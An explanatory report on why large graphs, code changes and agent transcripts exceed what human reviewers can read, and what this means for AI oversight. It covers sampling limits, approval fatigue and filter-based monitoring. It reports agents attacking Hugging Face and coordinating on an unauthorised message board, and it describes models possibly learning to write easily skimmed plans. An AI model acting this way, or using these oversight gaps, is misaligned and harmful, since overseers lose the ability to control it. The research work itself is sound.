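# Making large machine-generated graphs and outputs readable for people, and what AI oversight needs from it

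## What is too large to read, and who has to read it

Computer programs have long produced more than their users can read, and AI systems have made the problem worse. A language model (a program trained on text to write and answer questions) can map the ideas in an author's collected works, add a million lines to a piece of software in under two weeks, or produce a record of several days of its own activity. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is right and whether the system that produced it is safe to use. This report is about how to present such material so that a person can understand and judge it.

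### Graphs and two ways to show them

Much of this material takes the form of a graph, which is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. For example, four towns, A, B, C and D, might lie at the corners of a square, in that order around it, with a road along each side and a fifth across the diagonal from A to C. In a node-link diagram of these roads, the towns (nodes) are dots and the roads (edges) are lines. A reader sees at once that no road runs straight from B to D and that the trip goes through A or C. Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, surveyed 152 experiments on such drawings and gave a graph of this size, four nodes and five edges, as an example of one that people understand without any interactive help.

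The density of a graph is the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, here 5/4 or 1.25. The survey calls this "linear density" because some researchers use "density" for the share of possible edges that exist. Denser graphs are harder to read because each added edge is another line that can cross or cover the others. Past a certain point, the lines merge into a tangle, which researchers call a hairball.

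An adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table. Each node has one row and one column, and a 1 marks a pair that an edge joins:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Edges never cross in a matrix, however many there are, but paths are hard to follow because the reader has to jump from a row to a column and back at every step. An earlier experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues compared matrices with node-link diagrams on graphs of up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges. According to *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020), matrices worked better for many tasks with dense graphs, but finding paths in them remained very difficult at any density.

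### What the machines produce

A knowledge graph records concepts or facts as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and language models can now extract one from documents. *Viveka-Insight* (2026) describes a graph built from the complete works of the Indian religious teacher Swami Vivekananda. A language model listed the concepts in each paragraph, and a program then linked two concepts if their labels were close in meaning or if they appeared in the same paragraph at least twice. The resulting graph has 8,362 concepts and 55,872 edges, or about 6.7 edges per concept. When two annotators checked the edges, only 60% were correct by a strict standard. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) reports a much larger graph, with 937.3 million nodes and 5.96 billion edges, built from a portion of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

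In an attribution graph, the nodes are parts of an AI model's computation, and the edges show how much each part contributed to one particular output. The nodes are often features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers find by training a second model and can often interpret. Researchers prune these graphs before looking at them by removing the nodes and edges that contribute least. The pruned graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) have from about 80 to about 585 nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a model that generates images. For features in the image part of that model, pruning reduced the average number of edges from about 1.8 million to about 20,700. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes and still had far more edges than anyone could trace by eye.

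An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its transcript is the full record of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the later investigation, says about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also says OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand transcripts.

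Software is the most familiar case. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts how he had Claude, the language model of his employer Anthropic, translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language into another. The work took 11 days and added more than a million lines; at its peak the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Programmers normally read each other's changes before they accept them, and Sumner puts the difficulty as a plain question: "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase.)

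Proofs can be larger still. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a version with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. Some of that is software-generated padding, but the proof is about 10.5 million lines without it, according to a technical report from Anthropic.

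### The people who have to judge it

The readers of these outputs include scholars, interpretability researchers, incident investigators, software maintainers and referees of mathematical journals. When the output comes from an AI system, the overseer is the person who must judge the work and act on that judgement. A summariser is the model or program that turns a large output into a short account for the overseer.

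Developers train models on people's judgements of AI output, so that the models learn to produce more of what the judges approved. Companies and governments also depend on human judgement to decide whether to release, restrict or shut down a system.

Both uses assume that the judge can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision reliable when that assumption becomes doubtful. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. The size of the output raises the same problem even when the supervisor has the skills. A programmer who could find the fault in any single page of Bun's new code may still miss it because there are too many pages.

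### What the eye can tell apart

"Too large to read" covers at least three separate limits, though people often treat them as one. A remedy for one limit may not help with the others.

The simplest limit is visual. Overlapping lines look like one line, and a screen has a limited number of pixels. An adjacency matrix for the 8,362 Vivekananda concepts would have almost 70 million cells. Even at one pixel per cell, it would fill about 34 high-definition screens.

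Larger displays raise this limit considerably for some tasks. In their 2018 survey, Yoghourdjian and colleagues cite a test by Yost and North in which the display grew from 2 to 32 megapixels and the amount of data on it grew twentyfold. People took three times as long to complete their tasks, but their accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%. The tasks were search and comparison, which let the viewer deal with one spot at a time. Yoghourdjian and colleagues doubt that the result applies to tasks about how things connect. They also repeat a distinction from earlier work between what people can perceive and what they can mentally manage, since a reader may see a drawing clearly and still be unable to understand it.

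### What working memory can hold

Working memory holds a few things in mind while a person thinks about them. Psychologists measure its capacity in chunks, where a chunk is anything the person already knows as one unit. For example, the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks unless the reader recognizes them as the year the Second World War ended, which makes them one chunk.

The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven more as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device than as a real limit, and that the actual capacity is three to five chunks, with an average of about four. The lower figure appears when an experiment stops people from regrouping the items into larger chunks or rehearsing them silently. *Colors, characters, locations,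 and shapes* reviews work in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

One standard test shows how researchers arrive at such numbers. A person sees *N* coloured squares for a moment, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether one particular square has changed colour. Suppose the person can hold *k* of the squares. If the question concerns one of those, the answer is right; otherwise the person guesses and is right half the time. It follows that

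*k* = *N* × (*H* + *C* − 1),

where *H* is the share of real changes that the person detects and *C* is the share of unchanged squares that the person correctly calls unchanged. With eight squares and 75% correct on both counts, *k* is 8 × 0.5, or 4.

Psychologists do not agree that working memory has a capacity of four. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) note that this estimate has wide support, but that other researchers have repeatedly found six or seven. They gave the same people the coloured squares test and one used by those other researchers, in which participants learn a different key press for each of nine visual features, then respond to figures that combine several of them. The second test gave an estimate about one unit higher. They propose that both tests draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it in the squares test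 to remember what they are supposed to do. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether that unit is counted.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for readers of machine output, because both four and seven are far below 8,362. Neither number sets a maximum size for a drawing, since a reader can look back at the page instead of holding all of it in mind. But the research does explain why grouping helps. The four towns and five roads make nine separate items, more than either estimate allows, yet they are easy to remember as "a square with one diagonal".

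Cognitive load theory, which began in research on teaching, applies the same idea to whole tasks. Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on limited working memory, and the 2020 study by Yoghourdjian and colleagues describes the theory's three components. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, extraneous load comes from how the information is presented, and germane load is the effort of building and practising lasting mental patterns. A clearer graph layout lowers only the extraneous load, so a question that is hard because thousands of things interact stays hard. The drawings in that study were far smaller than most machine-made graphs, yet at a density of 6, participants failed more than half the time to find the shortest path between two nodes in graphs with 50 or more nodes.

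### How many hours a reader has

The third limit is time, and it applies even to text that is easy to see and follow. Reading a million lines of new code at one second a line, much too fast for real understanding, would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. The 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would take about ninety working weeks.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days for the Hugging Face investigation. If they worked eight-hour days, they had at most 144 hours between them. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would have taken 194 hours, not counting any time spent on transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that there was too much data to understand events without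 relying heavily on AI tools.

### Four ways round the limits

An interactive tool can show the material one part at a time and let the reader choose where to look next. A program can compute a smaller version by a fixed rule, such as merging each closely linked group of nodes into one supernode. A language model can read everything and report on it in ordinary prose. Whoever commissions the work can also ask for the result in a form that people can check without reading it all, as Lean allows for the Fermat proof.

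In all four cases the overseer acts on something much smaller than the original. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a summary or similar aid helps overseers reach better judgements or only faster and more confident ones. It also depends on how often summaries omit or misstate something that would have changed the decision. Researchers call a summary faithful if its source supports everything it states, but a faithful summary of a thousand transcripts can still omit the one that mattered.

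## How large a drawn graph people can read

The simplest way to present a graph is to draw all of it. For a long time, researchers rarely asked how large such a drawing can get before people can't read it. In the 2018 survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, three quarters of the 152 experiments used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Most of the others tested interactive tools that showed only a small part of the graph at a time, often without reporting how many nodes participants saw.

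Experimenters favoured round numbers such as 20, 50 and 100 nodes, which suggests that they chose the sizes somewhat arbitrarily. Some tried larger graphs first, then switched to smaller ones. One team found that 120 nodes and a density of 2.5 were the most that people could handle in under two minutes per task. Others used smaller graphs only to keep the sessions short. Several of the survey's authors had done this in their own experiments, although they did not expect people to fail on the larger graphs. The sizes in the survey are therefore weak evidence of what people can read.

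A few experiments showed people enormous graphs whole, but the tasks were undemanding. In one, people untangled a drawing of 7,885 nodes and 427,406 edges on a wall-sized display until they had a better overview. In another, people saw graphs of up to 113 million nodes and only rated how similar they looked.

### Finding a path across the drawing

In 2020, Yoghourdjian and a partly different team published an experiment of the kind the survey had called for, in which they deliberately varied the size of the graph. They showed 22 people node-link diagrams, each with two nodes highlighted in orange, and asked how many nodes lay between them on the shortest path. The right answer ranged from one to six, and participants could reply "unsure" instead of guessing. All the participants had a background in computer science, and they were not allowed to trace a route with the mouse.

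The experiment used 42 graphs, two for every combination of seven sizes (25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25) and three densities (2, 4 and 6). The graphs were generated with the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes end up very well connected, as in many real networks. The two orange nodes always lay on opposite sides of the drawing, so the path between them had to cross it.

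The table shows, for each density, the size from which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure".

| Density | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The conclusion puts the first limit slightly higher, at more than 100 nodes. At density 6, accuracy in graphs of 75 or more nodes was about 17%, the same as guessing at random among the six answers. The three limits look more alike when measured in edges. All three lie between 150 and 300 edges, but their exact values are unknown because the graph sizes went up in steps of 25 nodes.

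People often knew that they couldn't read the graph. Judging by the sample sizes for the paper's correlations, participants answered "unsure" in about 300 of the 924 trials, including nearly half of those at density 6. They took longer on larger graphs at densities 2 and 4 but not at density 6, probably because they soon saw that the task was too hard there and moved on. When the researchers excluded the "unsure" answers, response time rose with graph size at all three densities.

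The participants also wore a cap of 32 electrodes that recorded their brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), while an eye tracker measured their pupils. Wider pupils and stronger brain waves between 4 and 8 hertz usually accompany greater mental effort. The researchers combined accuracy, response time and the participants' own ratings into one difficulty score for each drawing. As difficulty increased, pupil size and the signal from most of the electrodes they examined first rose and then fell. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people stopped trying once a task became very difficult. This analysis excluded the "unsure" answers, so if this explanation is right, some people gave an answer even though they had stopped trying.

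The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The overall correlation between pupil size and hardness was only 0.09, and no EEG electrode showed a reliable one. A rise followed by a fall would produce such weak correlations, but so would noise, and the EEG data were very noisy. The heart measurements did not follow the same curve, perhaps because stress also affects the heart.

The EEG recordings showed activity mostly at the back of the head during tasks that participants found easy, which is consistent with judging the routes by eye. During hard tasks, other regions were also active, including the left front of the brain. The researchers think that people were then following routes step by step and comparing each with the best one so far, which they had to keep in working memory.

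### Why reading fails so quickly

Any two edges in a drawing might cross, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of edges. A graph with *m* edges has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 edges make 19,900 pairs and 300 edges make 44,850. Most pairs don't cross, because the layout algorithm (the program that decides where each node goes) keeps them apart. In one drawing from the experiment, with 25 nodes and 50 edges, 57 of the 1,225 pairs crossed. At the same rate, a drawing with 300 edges would have about 2,090 crossings.

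A graph with *n* nodes can be drawn without edge crossings only if it has at most 3*n* − 6 edges, and each edge beyond that limit adds at least one crossing in any layout. For 50 nodes the limit is 144 edges, so a graph with 50 nodes and 300 edges has at least 156 crossings.

The number of routes to check grows even faster. Since every edge has two ends, a node in a graph of density 6 has 12 neighbours on average. A reader starting from such a node has 12 first steps, about 132 routes of two steps and about 1,450 routes of three. At density 2 the numbers are 4, 12 and 36. Many of these routes lead back to the same nodes, but the reader has to follow them to find that out, and may take the wrong line at any crossing.

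Together, these effects produce the hairball. Jankun-Kelly, Dwyer and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Scalability Considerations for Multivariate Graph Visualization* that a high-resolution laptop screen has enough pixels to show about a million separate nodes in a node-link diagram. People in the 2020 experiment were failing with 100 nodes or fewer, so they were not limited by the number of pixels.

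Yoghourdjian and colleagues also looked at which features of a drawing predicted how hard it was. The number of edges, the number of nodes, and a measure of all the crossings that gives more weight to narrow angles each accounted for about 70% of the variation between drawings. Features of the shortest path were weaker predictors. Crossings on that path accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation, depending on how the researchers measured them, and neither the path's length nor its straightness was among the twelve best single predictors. Length and crossings together, however, accounted for about 84%. The analysis cannot show which feature makes a drawing hard, because larger graphs have both more edges and more crossings.

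An earlier experiment by Ware and colleagues found the opposite: the length and straightness of the shortest path mattered most, and the total number of crossings was a poor predictor. But the graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and participants answered 93% of the questions correctly. They probably found the right path almost at once, so only the features of that path could slow them down. In a hairball, people also have to examine many wrong paths, so the rest of the drawing affects them too.

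### What a better layout can do

A layout algorithm that places the nodes well should make a drawing easier to read. Many algorithms try to minimise "stress", a measure of how badly distances on the page match distances in the graph. A common definition is

stress = Σ (*p* − *d*)² / *d*²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes, *p* is the distance between the two nodes on the page, and *d* is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. For example, suppose that the four towns A, B, C and D lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The towns along each side are one road apart and at distance 1, which is a perfect match. But A and C, also one road apart, are at distance 1.41, and so are B and D, which are two roads apart. The stress is 0.17 + 0.09, or 0.26. If we squash the square into a diamond so that A and C are also at distance 1, the stress drops to about 0.02.

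Mooney, Purchase and colleagues tested whether people can see stress in *The Perception of Stress in Graph Drawings* (2024). After some training, 75 novices looked at pairs of drawings with 10, 25 or 50 nodes and said which had the lower stress, or whether the two were equal. They were right 75.2% of the time, against 33% by chance, and larger graphs did not make the task harder. In a follow-up, *Stress in Graph Drawings* (2025), Mooney, Miller and colleagues asked 75 participants which drawing they liked better. The typical participant picked the one with less stress more than 80% of the time.

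In the same paper, 36 participants looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, and their accuracy rose as stress fell. Larger graphs were harder at every level of stress, and people gave up most often on those with 50 nodes. They spent the longest on graphs with 25 nodes, probably because the smallest graphs were easy and many of the largest seemed hopeless, much as in the 2020 experiment.

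The correlation between average accuracy and low stress was 0.94 for graphs with 10 nodes but 0.80 for those with 50. Mooney and colleagues take this as a sign that stress matters less in larger graphs, and they expect it to make little difference much beyond 100 nodes. The lower correlation is weak support for this, because the results could be more scattered even if the average benefit stayed the same. The improvement also can't all be attributed to low stress, since low-stress drawings tend to have fewer crossings and more evenly spaced nodes. A better layout clearly helps people read graphs of up to 50 nodes, but these experiments give no reason to expect that it would make a graph of thousands readable.

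### Matrices instead of drawings

An adjacency matrix has no crossings, so it might work where a drawing fails. In the experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues, it did so for many tasks on dense graphs, but not for finding paths. They used random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities. The densest had 36 edges per node, six times the highest density in the 2020 experiment. The seven tasks included estimating the number of edges, finding the node with the most links, finding a neighbour that two nodes share, and finding a path. Fekete (2014), one of the experimenters, later recommended node-link diagrams only for sparse graphs of about 20 nodes.

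Two studies with many more participants gave results more favourable to drawings. In *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks* (2019), Ren, Marusich and colleagues recruited 600 people online and gave each a network with either 20 nodes and 19 edges or 50 nodes and 71 edges. Pointing at a node highlighted its neighbours. People were faster and more accurate with node-link diagrams than with matrices, although the difference was smaller for the larger network. Those using matrices became faster during the session and nearly caught up. Both networks were very sparse, so the result does not contradict Ghoniem and colleagues' finding that matrices work better for dense graphs.

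In *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017) used a larger network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 edges between those that often appear in the same recipes. They later added a network of 332 US airports with 2,126 edges. *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* reports the results for both networks, from 864 participants in all. Node-link diagrams gave more accurate answers than matrices on five of the tasks about connections and less accurate answers on three. Matrices did better on two of the four tasks about groups of nodes. Participants could zoom, highlight nodes and, in the node-link diagrams, drag them apart.

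Other results are less consistent. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) reports an older experiment on graphs whose nodes are arranged in successive layers. People found paths more successfully as the number of nodes increased, with both drawings and matrices, and they always did better with drawings. Okoe and Jianu revisited the design of Ghoniem and colleagues and found that small changes in the tasks and the available interactions changed the outcomes significantly. In *Me! Me! Me! Me! A study and comparison of ego network representations*, Ehlers, Pahr and colleagues (2024) also note the many conflicting results in comparisons involving matrices.

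A matrix is still a reasonable choice for a dense graph when the reader wants to find groups or check whether two nodes are linked. Paths are still hard to find in a matrix, and large matrices have their own equivalent of the hairball. Jankun-Kelly and colleagues call it a "snowy waste", a grid full of dots with no visible structure.

### How far the limits carry

The limits in the 2020 experiment come from tests with 22 people and only two graphs for each combination of size and density, and they apply to a single demanding task. People can learn something from a much larger drawing if they only need a general impression, such as whether it has separate clusters. The 2018 survey shows that researchers adjust their questions accordingly. In experiments with 1,000 nodes or more, about 30% of tasks concern the detailed structure of a graph and 43% are overview tasks. But someone checking how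 a program got from one item to another has to follow a path, so an overview will not be enough.

How large a graph people can read also depends on its type. Yoghourdjian and colleagues describe graphs of RNA sequences that can have several million nodes and still show their main loops clearly, because few edges connect the distant parts. The graphs in the 2020 experiment had a few nodes with many edges, which tend to pull everything into one tangle. Results from one type of graph do not carry over to the other.

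Other people would probably do worse than the 22 participants, who had all studied or worked in computer science, where shortest-path problems are common. In the path-finding experiment of Mooney and colleagues, most of the 36 participants had little or moderate experience with network diagrams, and 31 of the 36 rated the tasks difficult or very difficult, even though no graph had more than 50 nodes. One said it was "difficult to see which node [the lines] terminated on".

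The ban on interaction probably made the limits lower than they would be in practice, since pointing at a node to highlight its edges makes them much easier to follow. But in an experiment mentioned in the 2018 survey, people made errors more than half the time on a graph with 900 nodes and 2,500 edges. The experimenters thought the graph had too many edges for highlighting to help.

Large graphs also remain hard to read in three dimensions. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025) reviews 59 papers on viewing graphs in virtual reality and similar displays. Only one study had tested how large a graph people can analyse, and errors in tracing paths rose steadily with the number of nodes and edges.

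According to Ren and colleagues, intelligence analysts typically look at networks of about 20 nodes and generally use no more than about 50. When their data contain more nodes, they first cut the network down to its key members.

Better tools, an easier task or a more convenient type of graph could raise the limits considerably, but machine-made graphs far exceed them. Suppose a practised reader could manage 500 nodes at density 6, ten times the size at which most answers in the 2020 experiment were wrong or "unsure". The concept graph from Vivekananda's works, which is slightly denser, would still be about 17 times too large. A typical pruned graph from the image-generating model would have few enough nodes, but on average these graphs have almost seven times as many edges as that reader could handle.

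## Why supervising AI depends on what people can read in the time they have

Most machine-made graphs are too tangled to read at any speed, but for logs, reports and code the main limit is usually time. Time also limits how well people can supervise AI, by an argument in four steps:

1. Human oversight works through judgements. An overseer approves an action, rejects a piece of code, rates an answer or stops a system.
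2. A judgement can reflect only what reached the overseer, together with what the overseer already knew.
3. Each overseer has a roughly fixed amount of reading time, while the output of AI systems keeps growing.
4. Overseers therefore see a shrinking share of the output, and their judgements depend more and more on how someone or something selected and presented that share.

Suppose an agent has repaired a program and the overseer reads only a one-paragraph account of the change. If the same paragraph could accompany a sound repair or one that opens a security hole, the overseer will reach the same verdict in both cases. Care and expertise help only if they lead the overseer to ask for more information.

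### Oversight as a budget

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* focuses mainly on cases where a person could eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but there are too many actions to spend that much time on each. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements from the same amount of human time, or equally good judgements from less. People often describe scalable oversight instead as preparation for AI systems whose actions nobody could understand.

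Overseers with 40 hours to judge 400 actions can spend six minutes on each. With 4,000 actions, they can spend only 36 seconds on each. Neither is enough for a fault that takes ten minutes to find. They also need some of that time to understand the context. A reply below the essay points out that to review an AI-written code change, a person needs to understand parts of the existing code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change.

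Some actions might be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole AI project, and then it makes no difference whether we call the check too expensive or impossible. But the essay's author expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. People could probably understand an action by such a system if they spent the project's whole budget on it, but not in the few minutes that each action gets in practice.

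Developers have some control over this budget when they train a model on human ratings, because they can collect many quick ratings or a few careful ones. If larger models learn more from each rating, fewer and much more expensive ratings may be better, though the essay leaves this question open. An incident investigator has no such choice, because they cannot control how many messages the agents wrote. Delay is a separate problem, because an agent that needs permission for a risky action may have to wait for the reviewer. A slow review therefore makes the agent less useful even if there are enough reviewers overall.

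### What a random sample can show

Reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, or almost 15 forty-hour weeks. That is about four times as long as the outside investigators had.

An obvious alternative is to read a random sample. If a share *p* of all transcripts shows some behaviour, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts all miss it is

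(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 shows the behaviour and someone reads 100. The chance of missing it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of missing must fall to 5%, which requires

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

A useful shortcut is that the reader needs about 3/*p* transcripts. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts would take 500 hours.

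The formula assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample. If only one transcript in a set of 1,000 is important, a random sample of 100 will include it 10% of the time, and a reviewer would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Small samples are much better for learning about common behaviour than about rare events. If a reader finds no example of something in 100 random transcripts, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of the collection. That may be enough to judge an agent's usual habits, but in a collection of 70,000 transcripts, the behaviour could still occur in up to about 2,100.

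### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is merged when it becomes part of the product.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

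By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Because there were also more developers, the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If each reviewer spent as many hours reviewing as before, they had less than a third as much time per line.

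| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments each month, while their approvals without comment about doubled. This is fairly direct evidence that the amount of careful reading each person does stays fixed as output grows. A missing comment doesn't prove careless reading, since the reviewer may have found nothing wrong, but it would be surprising if reviewers had suddenly begun to find so much less to say.

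He and colleagues found no sign that quality fell. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes dropped slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

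Anthropic has published similar figures about its own staff. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. If the waiting time stayed the same, agents that worked twice as fast would shorten a session by only 10%. But elapsed time probably includes hours when the employee was busy with something else, so the figure does not measure how long people spend reading.

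The same workforce study found that the share of interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* places the rise between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 and describes meta-work as setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. People, rather than other AI agents, do this work.

Press accounts disagree about how long employees would need to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that even nontechnical employees would need about half their workweek. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) puts the time at more than half a working day per week, which could be as little as a fifth of Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure.

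### Attention and skill

More reading time does not guarantee closer reading. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the system's current state. As a result, they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". One of their examples is approval fatigue. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and people who answer such requests all day stop looking closely at what they approve. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they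 see it before forming their own.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make later AI output harder to judge. Developers may treat approval as a sign of success and train models on it. A quick approval from an exhausted reviewer then counts as much as a considered one, and the model may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it in a deployed system. Their article is a position paper, and some of its evidence on declining skill comes from users' own reports.

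Experienced users' behavior is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving each step because they had found a better way to supervise, rather than because of fatigue or misplaced trust.

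In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether overseers notice faults. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a fault in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

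Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which results were available, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Each task involved a single function, so lack of time to read the code was probably not the main reason for the failures.

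Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not prove that slower reading would have helped those who missed a fault, because those who found one also spent time repairing it.

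A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after one that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but 11 cases is a very small sample.

This was also a laboratory study, with participants who had no stake in the software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying on artificial tasks and indirect measures. Professional reviewers who know the code might do better than these participants, or they might do worse after a full day of approvals.

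Readers who miss some of the behaviour they are looking for need to sample more transcripts. If a reader recognises a behaviour only 39% of the time, as in the experiment, a 95% chance of catching one that appears in one in 1,000 transcripts requires reading about 7,600 transcripts instead of 3,000. The rate for spotting bad behaviour in transcripts could be quite different, but any rate below 100% means more reading.

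### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene, override it or disregard it. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

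The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind do little to address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. An overseer with 36 seconds per case may have every power the Act requires but no basis for deciding when to use it.

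### More reviewers or better-chosen checks

The problem may be that companies employ too few reviewers or give them the wrong things to read. A large enough staff could finish the reading in time. Fifteen people could read the agents' 70,000 messages in about a week, and the software company could have kept the load per reviewer constant by doubling the number of reviewers.

More reviewers would also catch more faults, but with diminishing returns. If each had an independent 39% chance of finding a hidden fault, six reviewers would have about a 95% chance of finding it between them. In practice their failures would not be independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success ranged from 75% on the easiest task to 8% on the hardest. If each reviewer had an 8% chance, six would all miss the fault about 61% of the time, and it would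 take 36 to reach a 95% chance of catching it.

Dividing the reading among many people makes it harder to notice when agents plan something together. The evidence may be spread across messages that different people read, with no message alarming on its own. Somebody has to combine the readers' notes, and that person is again judging from summaries.

Choosing more carefully what to check closely is more promising. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend that companies watch agents closely where mistakes would be serious and lightly elsewhere. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. They also describe how Anthropic reduced the computing needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the first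 check flagged.

The same method can save people time. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 messages show a dangerous behaviour, and that an automatic filter flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. A person then has about 1,460 messages to read. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 12 hours, compared with 583 hours for all 70,000. But only 63 of the flagged messages are real cases, so the reader sees about 22 false alarms for each one. People's attention tends to fail during repetitive work like this. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones.

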